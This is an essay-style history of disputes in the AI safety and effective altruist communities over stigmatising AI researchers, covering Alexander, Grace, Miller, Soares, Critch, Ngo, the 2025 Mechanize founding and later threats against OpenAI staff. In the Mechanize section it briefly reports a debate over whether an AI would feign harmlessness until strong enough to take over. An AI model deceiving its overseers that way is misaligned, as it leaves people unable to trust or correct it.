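Later that year, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten took up lc's question and explained why most of the community was not fighting the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon did fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace did fossil fuel safety, and everybody went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this and that many of his readers wanted to know why.

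The safety community was friendly with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly because its own members had started and funded them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about superintelligence in his doctoral thesis and worried about it early. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way of making AI safe. Safety researchers who left OpenAI started Anthropic, and most of the $580 million it announced came, according to Alexander, from rationalists and effective altruists.

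Alexander stated the case for hostility fairly. Many people in AI safety believed that the best hope was to delay superintelligence, and AI companies were speeding it up. Environmentalists had shown that campaigns and regulation could nearly stop an industry, as with nuclear power in the United States. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would lose the movement all its support. He had in mind glaring a little at a friend who took a capabilities job, or campaigning for burdensome regulation.

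He opposed a shaming campaign because he thought it would mostly affect companies that cared about being shamed. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he argued, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might be worthwhile regardless of who got there first. This is a large concession because his argument depends almost entirely on the length of the delay.

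Alexander's other reasons concerned what the community would lose. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. They were willing to discuss shared rules on publishing dangerous results, and they might help draft regulation. Alexander believed that most AI researchers outside the companies were neutral or positive about safety. If the community declared war on their field, they might come to see safety people the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the argument for "betraying" the companies "pretty slim".

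Alexander's account of researchers' opinions was only his impression, and it was more favorable than that of a commenter in the 2017 LessWrong thread, who thought most ML researchers saw AI safety advocates as cranks. If the commenter was right and opinions had not changed since, there was less goodwill to lose than Alexander supposed.

### Whether the community was hostile before 2022

In a comment under Sotala's post, lc called LessWrong mostly neutral before April 2022. Another user objected that *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* and its comments showed otherwise.

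There is good evidence for lc's side. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours was still listing jobs there. agrippa, who badly wanted to find disapproval, found indifference. In the 2021 discussion of OpenAI, a commenter who now favoured open criticism, apparently the rationalist organiser Anna Salamon, said they had previously behaved as if some well-meaning group was deciding which conversations were safe to have in public. A LessWrong user later said that MIRI had also been much more willing to play along with AI companies before 2022 than after. By 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public outreach, as Malo described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

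But lc was wrong to think that nobody had raised the idea. A commenter on the April post had been discussing it on and off for five years, and for much of that time had argued against it for fear of antagonising the industry. The commenter changed sides after coming to expect AGI around 2030 instead of 2040. lc then withdrew the word "taboo", though others said it matched their experience. There had also been public proposals. In 2021 an EA Forum user asked why people weren't "freaking out" about OpenAI and listed things people might do if they were. One was for other AI organisations to refuse to hire anyone who stayed at OpenAI in a non-safety job. The user said they were not advocating any of this, and a commenter objected to proposals that would harm OpenAI's staff without much stronger evidence against the company.

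Before 2022, many people in the community disapproved of capabilities research, and some said so. Most public criticism was of OpenAI, and hardly anybody proposed doing anything about individual researchers. Even if the 2017 threats were real, they came from a few people and reveal little about the usual attitude. The evidence consists of recollections and a handful of threads, since nobody seems to have counted posts or surveyed members. Still, the response to lc's post suggests that private opinion had been harsher than public opinion. The post became one of the most upvoted on the site, and one reader wondered whether the supposed consensus against such strategies had ever been real.

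### Grace on antagonising researchers

In December, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In her experience, people in AI safety widely accepted that they should not speed AI up, but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. This distinction helps to reconcile the two accounts. Grace agreed with lc that there had been a quasi-taboo. She suspected that when people heard "slow down AI" they thought of sabotage or terrorism, and stopped thinking about duller methods such as lobbying laboratories to agree on when to pause. Her list of methods included public reproof and stigma for risky actions, which other writers soon proposed in more detail.

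Grace answered the worry that such efforts would turn researchers into enemies. Byrnes had predicted that researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites", and Yudkowsky had worried about alienating the top laboratories. Many people described campaigning for slower progress as "defecting" against friends. Grace argued the opposite. She said that researchers do not want to destroy the world and that many of them take the danger seriously, so asking them for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She added that they have no right to endanger everyone else. If safety people keep quiet while the companies carry on building, she argued, only the safety people are cooperating.

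She accepted that researchers might retaliate, but wanted people to call this a risk of punishment, not a betrayal. She also thought that talk of betrayal could create the hostility it was meant to avoid. In the same way, someone who describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner will eventually upset the partner, even if the evenings were innocent.

Grace's argument is strongest for researchers who share the fear, and she conceded that the matter would be more complicated if researchers were confident that they would not destroy the world. In a survey she had run, the median ML researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, and she asked how anyone in such a field could be confident that the work was safe. But a researcher who gives that answer may still think their own project is harmless or worthwhile, and may not feel that someone trying to stop it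 is cooperating. Byrnes was predicting how people would react, and a researcher can take offence even at a justified request.

Grace also used a game to challenge the race argument that Alexander had relied on. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a lone builder takes the other's ten units. If either player builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. When that chance is 50%, a player whose rival builds loses six units on average by building too and ten by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. So each player should do whatever the other does, and two players who trust each other can both hold back.

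The result depends heavily on the odds of disaster. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Someone who put the risk at 10%, a figure Alexander quoted, would still race. However, in the game, losing to a rival is exactly as bad as losing everything in a disaster, and anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than coming second would stop at much lower odds. Grace said that she had invented her numbers, and claimed only that people should not assume they are in an arms race before doing the calculation.

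Grace also argued that even if researchers would regard a campaign by the AI safety community as a betrayal of their friendship, most of the people whom AI might kill are outside that community and have no such friendship to betray. Any of them could ask for AI to slow down. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed in a reply on the EA Forum that there was little work on slowing AI in the strict sense. But he thought that Grace had grouped very different measures together, that some were already happening, and that many of her arguments were really a defence of AI policy in general.

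## Whether to stigmatise people who work at AI companies, 2023 to 2024

Grace had listed stigma among many ways to slow AI down, and in 2023 writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong began to argue about it directly. By then a moral campaign against AI companies no longer had to depend on a few thousand forum readers, because the wider public had become involved. Millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

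### Miller's prediction of a moral backlash

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) for an essay contest about the chance of AGI arriving by 2043. He thought most forecasters asked how hard the technical problems were and assumed that money and talent would keep growing. He expected the public to turn against AI and cut off both. The essay took no position on whether this would be good. When a LessWrong reader asked whether he was predicting or recommending a backlash, Miller replied that he was predicting one, but would probably argue in later essays that it might be a good strategy. He later called AI developers "betrayers of our species" at a conference of American national conservatives.

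Miller's argument depends on a difference between stigma and ordinary disapproval. People who dislike a career may still respect someone who is good at it. Once they regard the career as evil, he argued, they see everyone in it as tainted, along with anyone who does business with them. He expected the public to come to see AI careers this way because of lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and crimes committed with it.

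Miller imagined a world in which AI researchers were about as respectable as arms dealers or convicted sex offenders, with spouses filing for divorce and landlords refusing to rent to them. Researchers would then leave, because people who can train large models can also earn a good living in cybersecurity or video games, and because AI researchers were used to admiration and had no practice at coping with hostility. Investors would pull out, as many already avoid tobacco and gambling, and a company the size of Microsoft might have to drop its AI work to protect its share price. Lawyers, banks and cloud computing firms would refuse AI companies as customers. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against AGI, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting violations.

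The case for stigma is strongest on enforcement. Responding to the common worry that a ban on AGI would require governments to monitor every computer in the world, Miller argued that people who think an activity is evil will watch for it themselves. Stigma can also begin before any treaty exists, and it doesn't require persuading the researchers. Miller thought a few million committed people would be enough, because they would far outnumber everyone working in AI.

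A commenter called Remmelt added an argument about fairness based on the unilateralist's curse, which Vaniver had cited in 2017 as a reason not to attack anyone. Remmelt wrote that many communities with very different outlooks thought the AI companies were doing harm, and that the companies had gone ahead based on their own optimistic estimate of the risk. On this view, the companies were the ones acting alone, and a public backlash would be the rest of the world objecting.

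Miller supported his prediction with historical examples, including chemical weapons. He wrote that international bans were fairly easy to develop after people had seen the horrors of mustard gas in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but it left governments free to develop, make and store it, and they did. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, the United States and the Soviet Union built up large stocks during the Cold War, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. A treaty against developing and possessing chemical weapons took effect only in 1997, almost eighty years after the First World War. The scientists involved did not always suffer for their part either. Fritz Haber, who had directed Germany's gas programme, received a Nobel Prize soon after the First World War for his method of making ammonia, although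 some scientists protested.

The stigma may still have done some good. In Europe the armies of the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas and hardly used them in battle, though fear of retaliation could explain this as well as shame could. The example suggests that stigma can restrain the use of a technology long before it stops the research, but Miller needed it to stop the research within twenty years.

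Human cloning fits Miller's argument better, since bans followed quickly once people turned against it in the 1990s. One LessWrong commenter thought it the only close parallel, but said that the gains from cloning people are uncertain and the experiments are hard to hide. AI, the commenter argued, promises enormous profits and runs on computers that the rest of the economy also needs, and "doing AI" is much harder to define than using human stem cells. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI were speculative, and that a public that stigmatised AI would not believe in them.

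He also said political hostility had crushed intelligence research, behaviour genetics and his own field, evolutionary psychology. In the essay itself, though, he described people in such fields as self-selected for courage and disagreeableness. If AI went the same way, the researchers who stayed would be those who didn't care what others thought. Alexander had feared the same result among companies.

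Miller ruled out violence because he thought activists would lose their moral superiority if they used it. In the comments he wrote that keeping the backlash peaceful would require "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not enough to get researchers or executives hurt. The user havequick agreed that the backlash should be peaceful but doubted that anyone could or should try to measure out stigma so precisely. If an unstable person did something violent, havequick wrote, that person would be to blame, not whatever they had been reading.

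Miller's limit is hard to reconcile with his own description of the backlash, in which bodyguards and police may find researchers too disgusting to protect. He described this as something that might happen and did not call for it. But once a stigma has spread, the people who started it cannot stop it when they think it has done enough.

### Soares's request to stop

In a short LessWrong post, *Request* (2023), Nate Soares, who led MIRI, asked researchers to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He called this work "highly anti-social" and said it was likely to contribute to the destruction of everything he loved. He criticised the work severely but did not attack the researchers' motives or suggest that anyone shun them. He proposed other things they might enjoy, such as finding out why modern AI systems work as well as they do, preferably with people who had promised not to use the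 answers to push the frontier before they understood what they were doing. He thought that humanity had to build AGI eventually, but that building it without understanding it would kill everyone.

Stigma can work on researchers who think the accusation is nonsense, because they still have to live among people who believe it, whereas a request works only on someone who finds it at least partly convincing. A request is also much less likely to create the resentment that Byrnes predicted in 2022.

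Soares addressed his request to people who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes has the regrettable side effect of advancing capabilities. One commenter brought up ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had described the group's tests in a document about GPT-4, and that description may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself. The commenter guessed that the work had brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks at most, and thought its benefits far outweighed this. Soares replied that some alignment researchers made trade-offs he would not make, but that his request was not addressed to them.

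The exemption therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. Christiano's work on RLHF would probably qualify, regardless of how much it helped ChatGPT, but the same experiments would not if the researcher only wanted a better product. Outsiders can't easily check a researcher's purpose, and Soares acknowledged that some people who just wanted to do capabilities research would persuade themselves that it was relevant to alignment. The user M. Y. Zuo thought this defeated the post, since no reader would see themselves as the villain. Someone replied that many people see faster progress as a benefit and so have nothing to rationalise. At least one such person wrote in the thread that it was antisocial *not* to advance AI, because delay prolonged misery that a powerful technology could end.

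### Critch's case against vilifying OpenAI

Andrew Critch opposed the growing hostility toward OpenAI, although he was deeply pessimistic about AI. He had worked at MIRI, helped found several organisations concerned with the risk of human extinction, and signed the pause letter early. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), published a week before Miller's essay, he called himself a fan of OpenAI on balance and wrote that the world was vilifying it too much.

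OpenAI had released products that anyone could try and that visibly made mistakes. It had also testified to Congress and published its thinking on how to govern superintelligence. This gave critics more to work with than they had from companies that released and said less, so OpenAI received more than its share of the criticism. Critch called this shooting the messenger. He expected present and future companies to learn that openness attracts criticism, and to become less forthright. The public would then know less about the danger and be less able to organise against it.

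Hoffman had objected in 2017 to a different kind of openness, publishing research that helps competitors. A person can want OpenAI to keep its methods secret and still want it to talk frankly about risk.

Critch did not name a company that had become less frank because of criticism, and companies have other reasons for secrecy. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition as well as safety. Critch's argument is still a good reason for critics to think about what they punish. If they criticised a company that refuses to discuss extinction as harshly as one that discusses it and keeps building, companies would gain little by keeping quiet.

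Critch was sympathetic to OpenAI but thought regulators should probably ban Microsoft from training large models at all, because of its reckless releases. One commenter found this contrast odd, since Microsoft had been able to act as it did only because OpenAI chose it as a partner. The commenter thought the result had been fairly predictable.

Critch credited OpenAI's products with getting the public to discuss AI in concrete terms, but other replies to him disputed his favourable view of the company's effects. One commenter answered that somebody would have released a product like ChatGPT eventually, so the alarm would have come anyway, and that OpenAI had used up time alignment researchers needed, at a rough guess three to seven years. The same person thought OpenAI was better than perhaps 90% of the companies that might have taken its place, but not by enough to make up for the lost time.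 Another commenter, apparently Sotala, replied that the extra years would have been worth little because most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end. Like the dispute over RLHF, the question of whether OpenAI deserves the hostility depends partly on what would have happened otherwise.

Critch also gave the example of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. Critch had once found LeCun's opinions thoughtful. But Critch wrote that between about 2015 and 2020, numerous AI safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private, and he held many of them responsible for the lower quality of the debate that followed. Critch regretted not speaking up. He seems to have seen at least some of the rudeness himself, but he didn't quote any of it, and a reader asked for examples.

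One commenter thought LeCun was getting too much credit, since he kept repeating bad arguments after others had pointed out the flaws. Another said that even if LeCun was mostly to blame, rudeness would not persuade him and might not persuade the audience.

One reader thanked Critch because they had worried they might be the only person posting on LessWrong who held such an opinion. A year earlier, agrippa had complained that nobody at EA parties minded if a guest worked at OpenAI. These are two individuals' remarks from different communities, but at least one LessWrong user had begun to feel uncomfortable expressing approval of OpenAI.

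### People who "sell out"

Effective altruists also had to decide how to treat friends who took jobs at these companies. In a post from this period, an EA Forum user asked people not to criticise those who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

A job-seeker who replied to *Request* shows why someone might want such a rule. This person wanted to work in AI safety but found jobs hard to get, especially outside the United States, and the obvious fallback was an AI company. They understood that research on GPT-5 would advance capabilities, but were less sure about building web pages for OpenAI, infrastructure at a smaller company, or ordinary software at Google. One answer was to make products with existing models, and to avoid even web and infrastructure work for a company advancing the frontier. This is stricter than Soares's request, which addressed people who push the frontier "by your own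 hands".

Another commenter suggested that alignment organisations hire as many such people as they could, to keep them out of capabilities work. Someone replied that this would encourage people to seek capabilities jobs so that an alignment organisation would hire them instead. As long as there were few safety jobs, then, criticism of people who joined AI companies would often fall on people who had looked for safety jobs first.

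The best objections to a rule against criticism came up in another EA Forum discussion that year, started by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Remmelt argued that AI companies did too little safety research to make their products safe but enough to advertise themselves as responsible. If so, even someone who takes a safety job may be helping the company sell a dangerous product. Jobs also change people's opinions. The user Linch remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, and slowly growing cynical again after leaving. Another user, quinn, observed that the people best able to think clearly about the line between alignment and capabilities may earn more and worry less if they reach certain conclusions. People inside a company may not notice this happening to them, but friends outside are more likely to, and a rule against criticism would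 stop those friends from saying so.

These are reasons to argue with someone about a job, but they do not justify accusing that person of selling out, which means giving up a principle for money. Someone who joins Anthropic because they honestly believe they can make AI safer has not done that, even if they are wrong.

### Ngo's two futures

Ngo had started the discussion with a short post about the debate over pausing AI, in which he imagined two ways the safety community might develop. In the first, it comes to know more about the newest models than any other community. The best young ML researchers join to talk about how the models work, much as programmers gathered in early hacker culture, and they pick up the main ideas of alignment. When the public demands regulation, governments can recruit from a large pool of competent people.

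In the second future, the community becomes more like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most competent researchers. Some members exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support, and people who aren't depressed seem not to be taking the problem seriously. Campaigners block valuable alignment research because it might also speed up capabilities, as some environmentalists have blocked nuclear power. Alexander had cited environmentalism when asking why the safety community wasn't fighting the AI companies, whereas Ngo was more worried about what such a fight would do to the community.

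Ngo said he had exaggerated both futures, but he based two details of the second on real events. Someone had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler", apparently because the friend was an ML researcher. This is extreme personal abuse, though not a threat. Ngo told the story under his own name, but it is second-hand and he gave no date or setting, so it is weak evidence of how researchers are usually treated. He also knew of somebody who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem, and a commenter replied that they were doing the same. Ngo thought this was a bad habit for people whose work depends on understanding AI, and compared it to joining the early hackers without using a computer.

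Another commenter objected that the argument would be just as strong with the two futures reversed. The community of technical enthusiasts could make steady progress on alignment but far too slowly, while drawing more talented people into capabilities work and speeding up the race. The activist movement could copy what environmentalists did well, building broad coalitions, getting laws passed and moving hundreds of billions of dollars into better technology. The commenter wanted people to weigh particular proposals instead. Lukas Gloor made a related point about the first future, saying that some people who love the technical details lack the moral seriousness to hold back when they should.

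Ngo accepted that he had been appealing to intuition, and said that he too would like AI to develop more slowly. He replied that the reversed version compared what the two movements would achieve, while he also cared about how their members would think. Environmentalists had got money into renewable energy, but he thought alignment research was harder to speed up because it depends less on funding and its progress is difficult to measure. A movement that traded a clear view of the situation for political success might therefore end up worse off.

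He noted that readers generally disagreed with his post. Some thought the community didn't have to choose, because it could adopt what activists were right about and reject the rest. One cited research suggesting that radical activists draw people toward moderate groups, an effect social scientists have tested in experiments on other movements. Another commenter thought people wanted a pause because they now expected AGI sooner, not because they had given up on alignment research. This commenter guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go wrong, and hoped that any similar decline in AI safety would come too late to matter.

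A former organiser of the Fridays for Future climate protests wrote that the hostility in Ngo's second future did not match their experience. Climate activists and scientists had supported each other, and the protesters constantly told people to listen to the science. Ngo replied that people in some AI safety circles already saw capabilities researchers as opponents, a view that safety writers argued over at length in 2026. He thought a better comparison was an oil executive who wanted to learn how to reduce the company's emissions, and who would probably get a cold reception.

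Neither comparison fits very well. Climate campaigners can shun oil executives and still learn about the climate from scientists who work elsewhere. In AI, the people who build the most advanced models are often the ones who understand them best, so a safety community that drove them away would lose knowledge it could not easily get from anyone else.

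## The founding of Mechanize in 2025 and the charge of betrayal

The 2023 argument over people who "sell out" was about friends who took jobs at existing AI companies. In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a non-profit with close ties to the safety community, announced their own AI company, Mechanize. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, called one of the founders a traitor. Another founder, Matthew Barnett, wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor".

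Critics often made three complaints without distinguishing between them: that the company's work would do harm, and that its founders had misused money or trust from people who wanted AI to be safer and had been disloyal to former allies. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Epoch AI and its donors

Tamay Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and others started Epoch in 2022 to study what drives progress in AI and to forecast its effects on society. It publishes data on trends and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, an early funder of OpenAI. Epoch asked for donations on the EA Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024, so readers understandably thought of it as a safety organisation.

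People who want faster progress can also use Epoch's research. A forecast of when AI will be able to do office work helps a government prepare, and it also helps an investor decide what to build. Around the start of 2025, it became public knowledge that OpenAI had paid for one of Epoch's benchmarks. Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had helped start Epoch to get better evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said his staff held a range of views, and that people who disagreed with him could still rely on the work. AI 2027 and Situational Awareness, two well-known forecasts of very fast progress, had relied on it.

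### A company to automate all work

Besiroglu announced Mechanize on X on 17 April, according to Firstpost's *US researcher launches startup to replace all working humans with AI bots* (2025). His co-founders were Barnett and Ege Erdil. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay there for another month or so.

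The company's stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". It would build simulated workplaces where AI agents, programs that do tasks on a computer, could practise a job. Software would grade each attempt, and the agents would learn from the grades through reinforcement learning. The founders thought this could fix the main weaknesses of existing models, which were unreliable and could not carry out long plans. They measured their market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, and predicted explosive growth and much higher living standards. Besiroglu said that wages might rise in jobs AI could not do, and that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

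Many people on X objected to the plan because of its potential effect on human workers. Others thought it damaged Epoch. *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), a TechCrunch report, quotes an Epoch director who joked that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday. One reply to Besiroglu treated the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had fed directly into frontier capabilities work. Epoch did not immediately comment to Fortune. But it had shared the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which an EA Forum user took as a tacit endorsement.

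### What Elmore said

Dyos quotes Elmore's reply to Besiroglu, in which she asked how he could do this, called it "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI", and told him he was a traitor. Barnett reported the phrase "sellout and traitor" on the EA Forum without naming the speaker. The people who answered him took the speaker to be Elmore, and none doubted that she had said it. One called her post "pretty unreasonable". Dyos's quotation documents her use of "traitor", but the evidence for "sellout" is still Barnett's first-hand report. Both remarks criticise the person as well as the work, but neither is a threat.

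Barnett said the attack had come "simply because I cofounded an AI startup". In her reply to Besiroglu, Elmore gave danger to the world as her reason. Michael Dickens, another forum user, gave Barnett a different reason, that Barnett had taken AI safety money and was allegedly using the results to speed up AI. Elmore may have made that argument elsewhere, but her reply doesn't mention money.

Forum users also argued about whether Elmore was prominent in the community. She had helped organise effective altruists at Harvard and had written an influential forum post before she turned to AI. Marcus Abramovitch objected that PauseAI was on the fringe of the movement. He was not neutral, since Website Planet, citing TechCrunch, lists him among Mechanize's backers. Another user thought Elmore had deliberately given up influence because she found EA too constraining. Her prominence matters because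 Barnett presented her remark as evidence of how the community treats dissent, yet most people who discussed her wording thought it too strong.

### Whether the work is harmful

Critics who said Mechanize would do harm were applying the general argument against capabilities research to one company. Models were limited partly by their inability to carry out long tasks, and Mechanize proposed to fix that. One critic did not believe that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to build superhuman AI researchers.

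Barnett rejected the estimate of risk behind this criticism. He doubted that an AI would pretend to be harmless until it was strong enough to take over, and thought no single system was likely to become that strong. He also expected that people could check the behaviour of a system slightly more intelligent than themselves, then use it to help align the next one. A critic replied that experiments with weak models supervising stronger ones had mostly failed to support this. Barnett also argued that delaying advanced AI would lead to deaths, because the technology could produce medical treatments that would save people who are alive now.

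Barnett's most unusual argument was that a civilisation of AIs might have as much moral value as a human one. He wrote that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but disputed the assumption, common in arguments for AI safety, that it would end all value in the future. One reader answered that even someone who accepts this should want time to learn how to make AIs peaceful and cooperative. Another thought Barnett's reasoning came close to excusing genocide if the replacements were happier, a conclusion he rejected.

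Some of his premises were less unusual in EA than the reaction suggests. In a survey of effective altruists, 22% agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 47% disagreed. Agreement was slightly more common among those who considered AI risk a top priority, at 37% against 30%. However, someone can agree with that statement without supporting faster AI development.

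Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, also supported faster development, though he said this was his opinion, not Epoch's. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but did worry about the concentration of power and a gradual loss of human control. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about his family and friends, some of whom were old enough that a ten-year delay could greatly affect their health. He would not wait 100 years to reduce the chance of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, though he did not think anyone faced that choice.

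Sevilla's answer dismayed several effective altruists, because the movement asks people to give strangers' interests equal weight. But after a century nearly everyone now alive would be dead whichever option the world chose, so most of the benefit of waiting would go to people not yet born. As one commenter pointed out, Sevilla's answer depends mainly on how much weight he gives future people, and many effective altruists give them less weight than others do. One forum user misunderstood Sevilla's position and wrote that he was joining Mechanize, then withdrew the claim after Sevilla corrected it.

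Other people thought the alarm was out of proportion, because startups often announce enormous ambitions and usually fail, and larger companies were already trying to automate work. Barnett called the dispute a measured, academic disagreement, which understates it. A critic pointed out that he had gone beyond argument by starting a company, and that societies let philosophers argue that existence is bad without tolerating murder.

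### Whether the founders misused money or trust

Dickens at first described Epoch's donors as people who wanted to slow AI down. After another user, Chris Leong, questioned this, Dickens changed the description to people who wanted to understand capability trends in order to make AI safer. He said he did not know which results, if any, Mechanize was using.

Barnett denied the charge, saying he had never taken money given for slowing AI and spent it on speeding AI up. Mechanize had separate funding, and as far as he knew, the grant that had supported him contained no condition about slowing AI. The founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. Leong complained that "meaningfully" still allowed a lot of use. It did, but accusers should have to support their accusations, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that Mechanize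 had used Epoch's work.

Even without taking any data, the founders left Epoch with skills, reputations and detailed knowledge of AI trends. One commenter said they would consider a lawyer something of a traitor for spending several years at an environmental charity, learning at its expense, and then going straight to a well-paid job at a timber company, even if the charity's contract did not forbid it. Governments restrict what some officials may do after leaving, partly to avoid even the appearance of abuse. The commenter would "probably acquit" Barnett, but rejected his suggestion that an employee owes nothing to past donors unless a grant says so.

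Leong's own objection was that funders will hesitate to hire forecasters who doubt the danger of AI if earlier doubters used what they learned on the job to profit from faster AI. Forecasts would then suffer, because a staff of believers will produce biased ones. Leong called this "burning of the commons". This objection is the best version of the complaint, since it holds even if nobody broke a promise. Its weakness is that the founders had not agreed to limit how they used what they learned. An organisation that wants such a limit can ask for it before hiring, although some good forecasters would presumably refuse.

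In February 2023 Epoch had asked for money to last until September 2025. Donors received the research they paid for, but the director's opinions changed in the meantime. One forum user asked whether an organisation in that position should offer to return unspent donations. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, would then owe refunds for its shift towards AI.

The accusation grew in a later retelling, as the 2017 report of death threats had. A LessWrong user implied in a comment that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize itself. When challenged, the user explained that Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and recalled a post on X claiming that Mechanize's founders had worked on closely related things there. The user conceded that it would be a little too strong to say the founders had definitely built Mechanize while at Epoch. Another user called the original statement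 very misleading.

### Whether anyone was disloyal

Erich Grunewald, a forum user, checked the words "sellout" and "traitor" against their dictionary definitions. He argued that Barnett was not a sellout, since Barnett believed Mechanize would be good for the world, or at least not bad for it. Nor was he a traitor, since a traitor is disloyal to something they once supported, and Barnett had publicly argued against a pause for at least two and a half years. One listener to a long podcast debate between Barnett and Erdil said that by the end the two were almost openly laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk.

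Somebody objected that this defence might set the bar so high that nobody could ever be a traitor. The reply was that a former supporter of a pause who founded such a company would count as one. Besiroglu is a harder case than Barnett because he had co-founded an organisation that many associated with safety. Dickens thought Besiroglu had behaved badly but was unsure about Barnett. However, Besiroglu had expressed scepticism in a podcast with Sevilla and Erdil, and some of the disappointment came from people who had assumed anyone at Epoch agreed with them.

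The founders' sincerity answers the charge of betrayal, but Dickens himself wrote that their consistency did not change the fact that what they were doing was bad. Owen Cotton-Barratt was not persuaded by Barnett's case for Mechanize but thought Barnett had acted reasonably given his beliefs. He believed Elmore's feelings were honest but called it socially corrosive to make such an accusation publicly on the basis of feelings. Leong found it hard to condemn Elmore for saying what many people felt. He would not use "traitor" himself, because it turns one action into a permanent trait, though he was comfortable calling the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts". Another commenter disliked the word "traitor" because people in his country applied it to those with anti-war views like his.

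Barnett also compared the response to the behaviour of a cult, then admitted that the comparison had probably "generated more heat than light". He said he still considered himself an effective altruist in the ways that mattered. At one point his comment had a score of minus one, and a reader who found his defence unconvincing asked others not to downvote it below zero.

### Mechanize since 2025

Barnett complained of a personal attack and a hostile atmosphere, but did not report threats or any loss of work or money. The criticism did not stop the company, which raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report. By then its products were mostly training environments and tests for AI coding agents. One test, released in May, gives an agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game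 Boy Advance handheld games console. The company's long-term goal, according to its website as quoted in Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), was still to automate all valuable work.

In August Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The company had about 35 people, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed another Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August.

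Google's interest makes it harder to defend Mechanize as just another startup likely to fail. But it isn't a measure of how much the company has sped up AI, because Google was also paying for scarce staff. The deal also doesn't settle the complaint about donors, because a company can be valuable without having used anything that belonged to Epoch.

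## Threats and attacks against OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because it believed an activist wanted to hurt them. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama at the company's headquarters soon afterwards.

Both cases are better documented than the anonymous report of 2017. The records include police recordings and internal company messages from the first case, and video and court filings from the second. Much of what they contain is still allegation. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, and as of July 2026 his case had not gone to trial.

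### The lockdown of November 2025

Shortly before 11 a.m. on Friday 21 November 2025, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. On a recording of police radio, a speaker named the man and said he might have bought weapons to attack other OpenAI sites. According to WIRED, which did not publish his name, OpenAI's communications team told staff on Slack that he was from Stop AI, had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to the San Francisco offices before.

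The company told employees there to stay inside that afternoon and sent them three pictures of the man. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity" but that precautions would continue while the company assessed the situation. Employees were told to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing anything with the OpenAI logo. The company saw a danger to anyone a stranger could recognise as an employee, whether or not they did research.

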